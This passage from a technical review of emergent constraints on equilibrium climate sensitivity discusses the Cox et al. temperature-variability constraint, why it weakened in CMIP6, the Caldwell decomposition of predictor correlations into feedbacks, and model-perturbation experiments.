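Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, applied the idea to ECS. They used the one-box model that Hasselmann had introduced in 1976, which treats the atmosphere and upper ocean as a single body with one temperature:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt} = Q - \lambda T$$

Here $T$ is the departure of the global temperature from normal, $C$ is the heat capacity of the box, and $Q$ is the heating. The term $\lambda T$ is the extra heat that the planet loses to space when it is warmer. (In this section $\lambda$ is positive, the opposite of the sign convention in the earlier formula for ECS.) Doubling carbon dioxide adds a constant heating $Q_{2\times}$, and the temperature stops rising when $\lambda T$ balances it, so $\text{ECS} = Q_{2\times}/\lambda$. The model is the linear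 system above with a recovery time of $C/\lambda$.

If $Q$ is white noise with standard deviation $\sigma_Q$, the equation has a standard solution for the variance of the temperature, $\sigma_T^2$, and for the correlation between one year's temperature and the next, $\alpha$:

$$\sigma_T^2 = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{2\lambda C}, \qquad \alpha = e^{-\lambda/C}$$

Both depend on the heat capacity, which is unknown. But $-\ln\alpha$ equals $\lambda/C$, so dividing the variance by it makes $C$ cancel. Cox and his co-authors call the square root of the result $\Psi$:

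$$\Psi = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{-\ln\alpha}} = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{ECS} = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{Q_{2\times}}{\sigma_Q}\,\Psi$$

Two invented planets both have $C = 8$, $\sigma_Q = 0.5$ and $Q_{2\times} = 3.5$ (in watts per square metre, degrees and years). The first has $\lambda = 1.6$ and an ECS of 2.2 °C, and the second has $\lambda = 0.8$ and an ECS of 4.4 °C. The typical size of the temperature swings, $\sigma_T$, is 0.10 °C on the first planet and 0.14 °C on the second, and the year-to-year correlation is 0.82 and 0.90 respectively. Unlike either statistic alone, $\Psi$ doubles along with ECS, from 0.22 to 0.44 °C, because it combines the size of the swings with how long they last.

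Scientists could calculate $\Psi$ from thermometer records, but not $Q_{2\times}/\sigma_Q$, because satellite records of the planet's radiation were too short to give a reliable figure for the noise, and nobody can directly observe the heating from doubled carbon dioxide. Cox and his co-authors found that this ratio was only weakly correlated with ECS across their models, so they treated it as a constant equal to the model average. The theory then predicted a slope of 12.2 for a plot of ECS against $\Psi$.

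They tested this on 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre. Where a centre had several versions, they chose the one that best matched the observed warming. To isolate the random part of the temperature, they moved a 55-year window along the record from 1880 to 2016, removed a straight-line trend within each window and calculated $\Psi$ from what was left. The correlation between $\Psi$ and ECS was 0.77, and the fitted slope was 12.1. With the observed $\Psi$, the fitted line gave an ECS of 2.8 °C, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had long given a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

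This result was impressive because the fluctuations around the historical warming apparently distinguished models with high ECS from those with low ECS, which had reproduced the warming itself about equally well. But the match between 12.2 and 12.1 is less striking than it looks, because Cox and colleagues tried a range of window widths and settled on 55 years, where the uncertainty in ECS was smallest, and the theory also fits the slope best at that width.

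### Objections to the constraint

Three groups published comments later in 2018. Much of the argument was about whether subtracting a straight line leaves only random noise. Volcanic eruptions, changes in pollution and accelerating greenhouse warming all cause variations that a straight line does not remove. *Assumptions for emergent constraints* (Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira, 2018) showed that some of the response to these influences remained after the subtraction, and that better ways of removing it slightly weakened the relationship.

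Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018), in *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, tested the relationship in control runs, in which modellers hold greenhouse gases and other outside influences at pre-industrial levels so that all the variability comes from within the climate. The relationship held, with a correlation of 0.80 over the full length of the runs, which supports the theory. But in random stretches of 137 years, the length of the historical record, only about 7% of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.77, the original value. The line fitted to the control runs, combined with the observed $\Psi$, also gave a different ECS range of 2.6 to 5.4 °C (a 95% range), compared with 1.6 to 4.0 °C from the historical runs.

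The higher range shows that the original upper limit depended on outside influences. It is not a better estimate of ECS, because it comes from comparing an observed $\Psi$ that includes those influences with models that have none. When Po-Chedley and colleagues used only the years before 1963, the estimate rose to 3.3 °C, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 4.7 °C. They also found that $\Psi$ explained 42% of the variance in ECS, down from 59%, after they added six more models.

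In *Cox et al. reply*, Cox, Williamson and colleagues (2018) accepted that the detrending was imperfect but argued that the leftover signal helps. If every model receives the same forcing from volcanoes and greenhouse gases, the more sensitive models respond more strongly, which puts the models in order of sensitivity. They demonstrated this with simple one-box and two-box models tuned to imitate the CMIP5 ensemble.

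The reply defends the correlation but changes the explanation. The original derivation assumes only random noise, whereas the reply's version also assumes that outside influences are the same in every model and in the real world. The 2018 paper notes that the net heating over the historical period varies between models, so that assumption holds only roughly.

In *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity is an artefact of historical forcing*, a preprint of the third comment, Rypdal, Fredriksen and colleagues found that the best estimate of ECS depended on the width of the window. It was 3.4 °C for a 5-year window, 2.5 °C for 25 years and 2.9 °C for 75. When they left out the last forty years of data, the method gave 3.2 ± 0.7 °C. The models' values average 3.3 °C with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, so the observations added almost no information.

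They also pointed out that the one-box formula is a line through the origin, while the fitted line has an intercept that the theory does not explain. They put the observed $\Psi$ at 0.13 °C. Multiplying that by the slope of 12.1 gives only 1.6 °C, so the remaining 1.2 °C of the 2.8 °C estimate must come from the intercept. This seems to be the most damaging objection, because although the theory predicted how ECS should differ between models, a large part of the estimate for the Earth came from the regression alone.

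Critics also objected that the one-box model leaves out the deep ocean. This objection turned out to matter less. The 2021 review notes that similar formulas follow from models that add a second box or let heat diffuse into the ocean.

### What went wrong in CMIP6

When CMIP6 became available, Schlund and co-authors found that the relationship was much weaker in the new models, as were most of the other constraints they tested. The three researchers who wrote the original paper then helped to find out why. *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis for 1880 to 2005 with 15 CMIP5 models and 33 CMIP6 models. The correlation between $\Psi$ and ECS was 0.66 in CMIP5 and 0.31 in CMIP6.

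Part of such a gap could be luck, because many models have several historical runs, each with different starting conditions and its own random weather. Choosing one run per model at random, a thousand times, gave correlations from 0.14 to 0.82 in CMIP5. But the average correlation was 0.59 in CMIP5 and 0.18 in CMIP6, so the decline was real.

The derivation depends on three assumptions, which Williamson and colleagues checked in turn. The last has two parts.

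| Assumption | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| The one-box model describes temperature changes over periods from one year to about 55 | Adequate | Adequate |
| Detrending leaves only the response to random noise | Not strictly true; $\Psi$–ECS correlation 0.66 in historical runs, 0.64 in control runs | Not strictly true; 0.31 in historical runs, 0.13 in control runs |
| $Q_{2\times}$ is unrelated to ECS | Correlation −0.17 | Correlation −0.07 |
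| $\sigma_Q$ is unrelated to ECS | Correlation −0.09 | Correlation −0.58 |

The one-box model passes because $\Psi$ mostly reflects processes that take a few years, which one box captures well. The deep ocean responds over about 200 years, so removing a 55-year trend removes most of its effect. Detrending, which caused most of the argument in 2018, cannot explain the decline in the correlation either, because the correlation also collapsed in control runs, which have no outside influences to remove.

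What changed was the noise. In CMIP6, models with a high ECS tend to have a low $\sigma_Q$. Rearranging the formula for ECS shows why this is fatal:

$$\Psi = \frac{\sigma_Q \times \text{ECS}}{\sqrt{2}\,Q_{2\times}}$$

If $\sigma_Q$ falls as ECS rises, the two changes offset each other and $\Psi$ hardly changes. CanESM5 and GISS-E2-1-G are an extreme example. CanESM5 has an ECS of 5.66 °C and a $\sigma_Q$ of 0.41 watts per square metre, while GISS-E2-1-G has an ECS of 2.71 °C and a $\sigma_Q$ of 0.84. With each model's own $Q_{2\times}$, the formula predicts a $\Psi$ of 0.45 °C for CanESM5 and 0.41 °C for GISS-E2-1-G, even though CanESM5 is about twice as sensitive.

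The noise was far from constant in both sets of models, ranging from 0.34 to 0.95 watts per square metre in CMIP5 and from 0.33 to 0.93 in CMIP6. In CMIP5 these differences were unrelated to ECS, so they only scattered the points around the line. In CMIP6 they were correlated with ECS, which flattened the relationship.

To test whether this explanation was sufficient, Williamson and colleagues built a one-box copy of every climate model and drove the copies with random noise, repeating the control experiment 250 times. When each copy had its own model's $\sigma_Q$, the copies reproduced the correlations in both ensembles reasonably well. Giving every copy the same $\sigma_Q$ left the CMIP5 copies in agreement with the original models, but made the correlations from the CMIP6 copies generally much too high. The two sets of copies also behaved alike when they shared the same $\sigma_Q$, so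 their other parameters could not account for the difference between the generations.

### The corrected relationship

The formula also suggests a repair, dividing $\Psi$ by each model's own $\sigma_Q$. The correlation between $\Psi/\sigma_Q$ and ECS is 0.77 in CMIP5 and 0.71 in CMIP6, and almost the same in the control runs. Williamson and colleagues take this as evidence that the theory still applies.

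It is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because of how they obtained $\sigma_Q$. Nobody can read it off a climate model's output, so they calculated it by rearranging the variance formula:

$$\sigma_Q = \sigma_T\sqrt{2\lambda C}, \qquad \text{which makes} \qquad \frac{\Psi}{\sigma_Q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\lambda C\,(-\ln\alpha)}}$$

The size of the temperature swings has cancelled out, and the ratio $\Psi/\sigma_Q$ now depends on $\lambda$. Only $\alpha$, the persistence of the fluctuations, still comes from the year-to-year variability. But $\lambda$ also determines ECS, and the values of $\lambda$ and ECS come from the same simulation, in which modellers abruptly quadruple carbon dioxide. Some correlation between $\Psi/\sigma_Q$ and ECS would therefore appear even if the variability had nothing to do with sensitivity. The experiment with equal noise is better evidence because it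 changes one assumption and shows that the results respond as the theory predicts.

The slope does not match well either. When Williamson and colleagues pooled both generations and both kinds of run, ECS rose about twice as steeply as the one-box formula predicts and about 1.3 times as steeply as the two-box version predicts. The near-perfect match in 2018 relied on a different estimate of the noise and was probably partly a coincidence.

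Even if the corrected relationship is sound, it cannot constrain the Earth's ECS, because its predictor includes the Earth's $\sigma_Q$. Calculating $\sigma_Q$ as one would for a model requires $\lambda$, and anyone who knew the Earth's $\lambda$ would already have most of what they need to calculate ECS. Estimating the random heating from satellite measurements of $N$, the net radiation at the top of the atmosphere, using $Q = N + \lambda T$ also requires $\lambda$. Williamson and colleagues hope that someone will find an observable stand-in for $\sigma_Q$. Without one, if the real value could lie anywhere in the CMIP6 range, ECS would be uncertain by a factor of nearly three even with a perfect measurement of $\Psi$, because the formula makes ECS inversely proportional to $\sigma_Q$ for a given $\Psi$.

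The 2018 estimate of 2.8 °C is therefore hard to rely on, although it may still be about right. It depends on the assumption that $\sigma_Q$ has no systematic relationship with ECS, and the two generations of models give different results on that. In Hall and colleagues' terms, the constraint is again a proposed one.

The assumption that failed, that $\sigma_Q$ is unrelated to ECS, is a claim about a particular collection of models, and the one-box equation does not require it. Cox and his co-authors had checked a version of it in CMIP5, where it was true, but that did not guarantee it would be true in later models. An investigator who derives a relationship should therefore check whether a law of physics supports each assumption or whether the assumption merely happens to hold in the current ensemble.

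A derivation is still useful when it fails, because it leaves only a few possible causes to check. Most of the other constraints that weakened in CMIP6 have no simple theory behind them, which Williamson and colleagues say would make them difficult to investigate in the same way. For the temperature constraint, the question has narrowed to why $\sigma_Q$ became related to ECS. The group suspects clouds that respond to warming within a few months. An analysis of annual temperatures would count some of that fast feedback as noise, and cloud feedbacks vary more widely in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, but nobody has yet tested the idea.

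## Finding out which processes produce the correlation

Suppose shallow mixing predicts ECS because it thins low cloud. Models with strong mixing should then have a high ECS because of their clouds, not because of, say, vanishing sea ice. Caldwell and colleagues made this kind of expectation testable by splitting the correlation between a predictor and ECS into a contribution from each process. An investigator can then compare the largest contribution with the proposed mechanism.

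### Splitting climate sensitivity into terms

The calculation starts from $\text{ECS} = -F/\lambda$, where $F$ is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide and the net feedback $\lambda$ is again negative. Caldwell and colleagues write $\lambda$ as the sum of six feedbacks. The shortwave cloud feedback is the change in the sunlight that clouds reflect, and the longwave cloud feedback is the change in the heat that they trap. The albedo feedback comes from changes in snow and ice. The water vapour feedback comes from the extra water vapour, a greenhouse gas, in warmer air. The lapse-rate feedback comes from changes in how quickly the air cools with height. The Planck feedback is the extra heat that any body radiates as it warms.

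Because ECS is a ratio, it doesn't split neatly into a sum. Caldwell and colleagues therefore use a straight-line approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion) around the average model:

$$\text{ECS} \approx -\frac{\bar F}{\bar\lambda} \;-\; \frac{F'}{\bar\lambda} \;+\; \frac{\bar F}{\bar\lambda^2}\sum_i \lambda_i'$$

A bar means the average over all the models, and a prime means one model's departure from that average. The first term is the same for every model. The second is the effect of a model's forcing differing from the average, and the sum contains one piece for each feedback $\lambda_i$. Each of these pieces is a term $T_j$, measured in degrees.

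For example, suppose the average model has $F = 3.6$ and $\lambda = -1.2$, so its ECS is 3.0 °C. Another model has a forcing of 3.9 and a cloud feedback 0.2 above average, but is otherwise the same. Its forcing term is 0.3/1.2, or 0.25 °C, and its cloud term is (3.6/1.44) × 0.2, or 0.5 °C. The approximation gives 3.0 + 0.25 + 0.5, or 3.75 °C, and the exact ECS is 3.9/1.0, or 3.9 °C.

Caldwell and colleagues account for the missing 0.15 °C with an extra term for the error of the approximation, and they add a second term for errors in the feedback estimates. With both included, the terms add up exactly to each model's ECS. The approximation is least accurate for clouds, because the differences between the models' cloud feedbacks are not small compared with $\lambda$, but the two error terms generally contribute little to the correlations.

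### Splitting the correlation

The covariance of $X$ with a sum is the sum of its covariances with the parts. Dividing by the standard deviations turns this into a statement about correlations:

$$\text{corr}(X, \text{ECS}) = \sum_j \frac{\text{cov}(X, T_j)}{\sigma(X)\,\sigma(\text{ECS})} = \sum_j \frac{\sigma(T_j)}{\sigma(\text{ECS})}\,\text{corr}(X, T_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a standard deviation across the models, and $\text{corr}(X, T_j)$ is the correlation between the predictor and one term. The ratio $\sigma(T_j)/\sigma(\text{ECS})$ is that term's weight, which is large if the term varies a lot across the models. So a process contributes strongly to the correlation only if its term correlates with the predictor and varies a lot across the models.

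The weights depend slightly on which models supply data for each predictor. These are the averages:

| Ensemble | Cloud | Water vapour and lapse rate | Albedo | Planck | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 1.16 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| CMIP5 | 1.22 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

If a predictor correlated perfectly with the albedo term, albedo would contribute only 0.18 to its correlation with ECS in CMIP3 and 0.32 in CMIP5. The cloud term would contribute about 0.6 in either ensemble, even for a predictor whose correlation with that term was just 0.5.

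A weight above 1 means that the models differ more in their cloud terms than in ECS itself. This can happen because other terms tend to offset the cloud term, and this offsetting also keeps the total correlation from exceeding 1.

### Two predictors with the same correlation

In this invented example, two predictors both have a correlation of 0.60 with ECS:

| Contribution from | Predictor A | Predictor B |
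|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Forcing | −0.15 | 0.22 |
| Water vapour and lapse rate | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Albedo | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On an ordinary scatter plot, A and B would look equally good. To screen predictors, Caldwell and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the largest term should be at least twice the size of any other, unless there is a good physical reason to expect otherwise. Predictor A passes because its largest term, 0.60, is four times the next largest, but predictor B fails because its largest term, 0.25, is barely larger than the next, 0.22.

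Dividing B's contributions by the CMIP5 weights makes B look even worse. Its correlation is about 0.20 with the cloud term and about 0.35 with the forcing term, so it tracks forcing more closely than cloud. Cloud has the larger contribution in the table only because the cloud term varies so much across models.

The rule assumes that one physical explanation can plausibly involve one feedback, or perhaps two, but is unlikely to involve a blend of four. The factor of two is a judgement, and the rule is only a first screen. The dominant term must also be the one that the mechanism predicts. If someone had proposed A as a measure of sea ice, its 0.60 contribution from cloud would count against that explanation.

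Seven of the 19 constraints fail the rule in at least one ensemble. The correlation between the seasonal temperature cycle and ECS, for example, fails in both, which fits the earlier expectation that many things affect it.

### Why cloud feedback dominates almost everything

For most of the constraints, clouds contribute most to the correlation. In CMIP5, where the data allow a finer split, the largest contribution generally comes from shortwave cloud feedback. This is true even of the constraint that Cox and his colleagues derived from global temperature fluctuations, whose theory doesn't mention clouds. Clouds have a large weight because cloud feedback differs so much between models, so a quantity that correlates closely with ECS probably also correlates with cloud feedback.

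A large cloud contribution is therefore weak evidence for any particular cloud mechanism. *On the Emergent Constraints of Climate Sensitivity* (Qu, Hall and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a few thousand artificial predictors made of random numbers, selected because they happen to correlate well with ECS. Their correlations can also be attributed statistically to shortwave cloud feedback.

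A little algebra shows that this is what one should expect. Suppose a predictor is simply each model's ECS plus random noise. On average, its covariance with any term $T_j$ equals the covariance between ECS and $T_j$, so the share of the correlation that comes from $T_j$ is

$$\frac{\text{cov}(\text{ECS}, T_j)}{\text{var}(\text{ECS})}.$$

This is just that term's share of the spread in ECS. If clouds accounted for 80% of the spread, they would contribute about 0.48 of a meaningless predictor's 0.60 correlation, and the predictor would probably pass the two-to-one rule.

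A cloud mechanism proposed for a predictor that already correlates with ECS therefore has a good chance of passing the test even if the mechanism is wrong, so failing is more informative than passing. Qu and colleagues still say that their results for four published constraints increase confidence in those that had assumed a link with low cloud from the start. That seems fair, though the support is modest.

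### Where on the planet the correlation comes from

Many mechanisms also involve a particular region, which allows a harder test. The global value of each term is an average over the cells of the model's grid, so its contribution splits further:

$$\frac{\sigma(T_j)}{\sigma(\text{ECS})}\,\text{corr}(X, T_j) = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma(T_{jk})}{\sigma(\text{ECS})}\,\text{corr}(X, T_{jk})$$

$T_{jk}$ is the value of term $j$ in grid cell $k$, and $w_k$ is that cell's share of the Earth's area. Plotting the contributions on a map shows where the correlation arises.

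Lipat and co-authors proposed a constraint that depends heavily on location. Their $X$ is the latitude of the southern edge of the Hadley circulation in the southern summer. This edge moves towards the pole as the climate warms, and clearer subtropical skies replace cloudy midlatitude ones. A model whose edge is already far south has less cloud left to lose this way, so it should have a lower ECS. The correlation has a magnitude of 0.46, of which cloud contributes 0.39 and forcing 0.07. On the map, the band between the subtropics and midlatitudes stands out more than it does for other constraints, but most of the correlation comes from elsewhere. Caldwell and colleagues leave this constraint unconfirmed because nobody has explained how the edge of the circulation would affect clouds deep in the tropics.

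Caldwell and colleagues judge index $D$, Sherwood and colleagues' measure of large-scale shallow mixing, more leniently. Its correlation of 0.40 consists of 0.46 from cloud, −0.15 from forcing and 0.09 from everything else. $D$ is calculated over the tropical Atlantic and the East Pacific. Clouds there contribute a lot, but clouds in the West Pacific contribute more. Caldwell and colleagues nevertheless call the constraint credible, because it is unclear whether the cloud changes should occur in the region where $D$ is calculated. The test is therefore easier to pass when the proposed mechanism doesn't specify a location.

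The maps have the same bias as the global totals. The tropical Pacific matters for nearly every predictor because the models' cloud feedbacks and forcings vary most there. We should therefore expect a contribution from there whatever the mechanism, and an unusually strong signal elsewhere is more informative about the mechanism.

### A Southern Ocean link that tuning may have created

In 2010 Trenberth and Fasullo reported a correlation of −0.73 across 13 CMIP3 models between ECS and the net radiation entering the Southern Hemisphere at the top of the atmosphere. Their explanation was that a model with too little cloud over the Southern Ocean lets in too much sunlight today but has room for more cloud as the climate warms, which lowers its ECS. The same explanation underlies Tian's rainfall constraint.

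*Reexamining the relationship between climate sensitivity and the Southern Hemisphere radiation budget* (Grise, Polvani and Fasullo, 2015) found no physical explanation for this relationship, although Fasullo was an author of both studies. The relationship disappeared in CMIP5. It held only in models whose subtropical clouds are unrealistically bright. According to Caldwell and colleagues, these are most of the CMIP3 models but only half of the CMIP5 models. Even in CMIP3, the subtropics contributed as much to the correlation as the Southern Ocean did.

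Caldwell and colleagues suggest that the connection between clouds in two distant regions is an artefact of tuning. Modellers adjust uncertain parameters until the modelled planet reflects about as much sunlight as satellites observe, and this can link regions that have no physical connection. For example, if warm and cold oceans cover equal areas and must reflect 100 watts per square metre on average, a model whose warm oceans reflect only 90 needs 110 from its cold oceans. If the clouds over warm oceans control ECS, the brightness of the clouds over cold oceans will also correlate with ECS, even though it doesn't affect ECS.

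Siler and co-authors suggested that compensation of this kind explains why cloud feedback has opposite correlations with cloud brightness in warm and cold regions. Tuning can also link different properties of the same clouds. According to McCoy and colleagues (2016), when models are tuned to match observed reflected sunlight, those in which cloud water freezes at a higher temperature have more cloud cover and less liquid water in their clouds. The CMIP5 models show the same pattern.

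Grise and colleagues think the subtropics are a more likely source of the correlation, particularly where solid sheets of low cloud break up into scattered cumulus. Many models lose cloud there as carbon dioxide rises. Losing a bright cloud lets in more sunlight than losing a dim one, so the models with brighter subtropical cloud today should warm more. Unlike the Southern Ocean explanation, this one puts the predictor and the feedback in the same place.

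### The verdicts on 19 constraints

Caldwell and colleagues combined the decomposition with a check on whether each correlation appears in both generations of models. They judged four constraints credible, six not credible and three ambiguous. Another six had no mechanism clear enough to test. In the table below, each constraint is named after the first author of the paper that proposed it. The correlations with ECS are for CMIP3 and then CMIP5, using only models with enough output for the decomposition. A dash means there were no data.

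| Constraint | Predictor | Correlation | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credible** | | | |
| Sherwood D | Large-scale shallow mixing | 0.47 / 0.40 | Mainly shortwave cloud, as proposed |
| Brient Shal | How shallow tropical low cloud is | – / 0.38 | Mainly shortwave cloud, as proposed |
| Zhai | Seasonal response of low cloud to sea temperature | −0.80 / −0.73 | Proposed process and region |
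| Brient Alb | Response of low-cloud brightness to sea temperature | – / −0.71 | Proposed process and region |
| **Not credible** | | | |
| Covey | Seasonal temperature cycle | −0.36 / 0.35 | Changes sign between ensembles |
| Trenberth | Southern Hemisphere radiation | −0.56 / −0.22 | Weak in CMIP5; mostly not from the proposed mechanism |
| Fasullo D | Humidity of the dry subtropics | −0.78 / −0.26 | Weak in CMIP5; no testable mechanism |
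| Fasullo M | Humidity of the moist tropics | 0.74 / 0.15 | Weak in CMIP5; no testable mechanism |
| Sherwood S | Small-scale shallow mixing | 0.64 / 0.37 | Mostly not from shortwave cloud in CMIP5 |
| Sherwood LTMI | Sum of S and D | 0.62 / 0.65 | Mixes a credible index with one that is not |
| **Ambiguous** | | | |
| Lipat | Southern edge of the Hadley circulation | – / −0.46 | Expected region contributes, but others contribute more |
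| Qu | Year-to-year response of low cloud to sea temperature | −0.61 / −0.29 | Other terms cancel the expected effect in CMIP5 |
| Cox | Global temperature fluctuations | – / 0.63 | Mechanism not tied to any one feedback or region |
| **No testable mechanism** | | | |
| Volodin | Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern midlatitudes | −0.42 / −0.60 | Unclear why today's pattern should predict the change |
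| Siler | Cloud brightness over warm and cold seas | – / 0.54 | Same problem as Volodin |
| Klein ctp-tau | Errors in cloud height and thickness | – / −0.74 | No mechanism proposed |
| Klein TCA | Errors in total cloud cover | – / −0.71 | No mechanism proposed |
| Su | Errors in the pattern of humidity | – / 0.58 | Link from present errors to future change missing |
| Tian | Excess rain in the southeast Pacific | −0.52 / −0.60 | Explanation too loose to test |

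The strength of a correlation has little to do with whether the constraint is judged credible. Klein ctp-tau has the strongest CMIP5 correlation in the table, but that correlation comes from only nine models and has no explanation. Brient Shal is judged credible with a correlation of 0.38.

The results for Sherwood and colleagues' indices are a problem for their argument. The sum of $S$ and $D$ predicts ECS much better than either index alone, but in CMIP5 only $D$'s correlation comes mainly from the expected feedback. $S$, the small-scale index, already had less direct evidence. The choice of index also affects the ECS estimate, because only models with an ECS above 3.4 °C match the observed $D$, whereas $S$ and the sum imply values closer to the middle of the models' range.

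The Qu constraint shows how a process can work as proposed and still produce a weak correlation. Caldwell and colleagues split the shortwave cloud term into changes in cloud amount and changes in how strongly clouds scatter light. Changes in cloud amount over the cool subtropical oceans contributed to the expected negative correlation, but changes in scattering cancelled that contribution.

All four credible constraints suggest that ECS is higher than the average of the CMIP5 models, but they may amount to fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. All of them concern tropical low cloud, Zhai and Brient Alb share a physical mechanism, and every credible constraint except Brient Shal correlates significantly with the others. Among all 19 constraints, Caldwell and colleagues found 64 significant correlations between pairs, when chance would produce about 15. They say nobody should combine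 constraints into a single estimate of ECS before understanding how they are related.

### When the feedbacks themselves are correlated

In 2015 Klein and Hall proposed that a trustworthy constraint should have "no multiple influences", meaning that several independent processes should not affect its predictor or its response. The decomposition, which Klein also worked on, suggests that no constraint on ECS can meet this requirement. In the models, the feedbacks and the forcing are correlated, so a predictor that is correlated with cloud feedback is also correlated with other terms. For almost every constraint, the lapse-rate term partly offsets the cloud term. Caldwell and colleagues call the requirement "probably unworkable" and propose the two-to-one rule instead.

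But the same correlations also make the new rule less reliable. Suppose only two terms matter, cloud with a weight of 0.8 and albedo with a weight of 0.25, and their correlation across the models is 0.7. Suppose also that a predictor measuring some property of sea ice has a correlation of 0.6 with the albedo term. If the predictor has no other link to clouds, its correlation with the cloud term should be about 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. Albedo contributes 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15, and cloud contributes 0.8 × 0.42, or 0.34. Cloud therefore passes the two-to-one rule as the dominant process, although the predictor measures sea ice.

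Some of the correlation between terms may not be physical. In the tropics, the contributions from cloud and forcing almost perfectly oppose each other on the maps. Caldwell and colleagues calculated both from the same simulation by plotting the planet's energy imbalance against its warming and fitting a line. They took the slope as the feedback and the intercept as the forcing. An error that tilts the line changes both together, which could create the opposition. They suggest estimating the forcing separately, from runs with quadrupled carbon dioxide and present-day sea temperatures, but they did not do this.

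*Emergent Constraints on Regional Cloud Feedbacks* avoids part of the problem by using regional cloud feedbacks as $Y$ instead of ECS. It reports strong relationships between the monthly and yearly variability of tropical clouds and the tropical cloud feedback, and combines them with observations to conclude that this feedback is probably positive. Still, a narrow target doesn't guarantee a known mechanism. It also found promising relationships in the northern midlatitudes and around Antarctica, but they did not hold across model generations and their physical cause is unknown.

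### Small samples and curved relationships

The verdicts also depend on the choice of models. The feedback estimates use radiative kernels, which are precomputed tables of how much a small change in temperature, humidity or albedo alters the planet's radiation. The kernels are inaccurate for some models, so Caldwell and colleagues at first used only the CMIP5 models with an error below 15% under clear skies. They later included all the CMIP5 models to get a larger sample, which made little difference to 17 of the 19 constraints. But the correlation for Qu weakened from −0.63 to −0.29, and the one for Brient Shal rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

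So under the original selection, one of the four credible constraints would have had almost no correlation to decompose, while one of the ambiguous ones would have looked much stronger. Caldwell and colleagues take this as a measure of the uncertainty in any such correlation, and they call all their verdicts tentative. It would help to know whether the same processes produce a constraint's correlation in CMIP3 and CMIP5, but they couldn't compare the two decompositions properly because only the CMIP3 runs included changes in pollution particles, and the CMIP3 data did not separate the two cloud feedbacks.

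A correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. If ECS were high in models with either very little or very much of some type of cloud, and low in between, the correlation could be zero even though the amount of cloud predicted ECS well. Comparing the average predictor in high-ECS models with the average in low-ECS models may detect some curved relationships better, but the result can't be split into terms the way a correlation can.

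### What a pass establishes

A constraint that passes gets its correlation with ECS mainly from the feedback that its mechanism involves. Brient Alb's predictor is how the brightness of tropical low cloud responds to sea temperature. Its correlation with ECS is 0.71 (ignoring the sign), to which cloud feedback contributes 0.87 and from which forcing subtracts 0.20. We would expect this if the same cloud process governed the response to both today's fluctuations and long-term warming.

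The same pattern would appear if some other feature of the models affected both responses, or if tuning had linked them. The decomposition contains only correlations, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities or show that changing $X$ would change $Y$. It does narrow the search for the common cause to one feedback, and sometimes to one region.

Qu and colleagues recommend treating every proposed constraint on ECS as a potential constraint on shortwave cloud feedback, and then checking for a physical link with that feedback. They warn that even if the link is real, the models could share a systematic bias in the other factors that determine ECS. For example, if every model underestimated some other amplifying feedback, even a perfect constraint on low cloud would make the ECS estimate too low.

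## Changing the models to see whether the response follows

Modellers can test whether changing $X$ would change $Y$. They alter the process behind $X$ in a climate model, rerun the simulation with more carbon dioxide, and check whether $Y$ changes in the direction and by roughly the amount expected from the mechanism. This is the closest the field comes to a controlled experiment, though it is done on a model rather than the real climate.

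### Altering one process by hand

Several low-cloud constraints use cloud's response to sea surface temperature as their predictor. Breul, Ceppi and Nowack (2025), in *The importance of stratocumulus clouds for projected warming patterns and circulation changes*, changed that response in a coarse version of the Community Earth System Model. The model's low cloud hardly reacted to sea temperature on average over the parts of the Pacific where air sinks, whereas real cloud shrinks when the sea is warm. They added a rule that removes 3 percentage points of low cloud cover for each degree the local sea is warmer than usual. Only the radiation calculation uses the altered cloud, so the rule has no direct effect on rain or wind, and the model's average sea temperatures stayed almost the same.

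They then quadrupled carbon dioxide in the original and altered versions, with three 150-year runs of each. The projected eventual warming was 6.25 °C in the original and 6.63 °C in the altered version, an increase of about 6%. (Doubling carbon dioxide would cause roughly half as much warming.) The heating from carbon dioxide was nearly identical in the two versions, so the extra warming had to come from feedbacks. In the first 20 years it came from clouds, as the mechanism predicts. After that, differences in sea ice loss and land reflectivity offset the extra cloud feedback, probably by chance.

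Cloud cover changed by more than the rule required. In the original version, low cloud cover in these regions grew by 1.39 percentage points per degree of global warming over the first 20 years, and in the altered version it fell by 2.44. The rule directly accounts for 2.40 points of that 3.83-point difference. The other 1.43 points arose because the altered clouds changed where the ocean warmed, which changed the clouds further. In a model whose parts all interact, even a precise change has side effects, so an investigator has to check the intermediate steps as well as the final warming.

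The experiment supports the link between low-cloud sensitivity and global warming. It cannot show that real clouds respond to a century of warming as they do to a warm year, because the rule applies the same 3 points per degree in both cases.

### Building an ensemble from one model

A perturbed-parameter ensemble extends this approach to many versions of one model. Klocke, Pincus and Quaas (2011), in *On constraining estimates of climate sensitivity with present-day observations through model weighting*, built a 500-version ensemble from the atmospheric model ECHAM5. They varied 12 uncertain parameters, most of them related to clouds, within fairly small ranges. To cover the combinations efficiently, they used Latin hypercube sampling, which divided each parameter's range into 500 slices and used every slice once.

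Each version first simulated a single year of the present climate, with sea temperatures fixed. Klocke and his co-authors ranked the versions by their errors in cloud, radiation and rainfall, and chose every tenth one for longer simulations that needed more computing. Those versions ran with a simple ocean, for ten years at present-day greenhouse gas levels and then for 50 years with doubled carbon dioxide. The temperature difference between the last ten years of each run gave the ECS.

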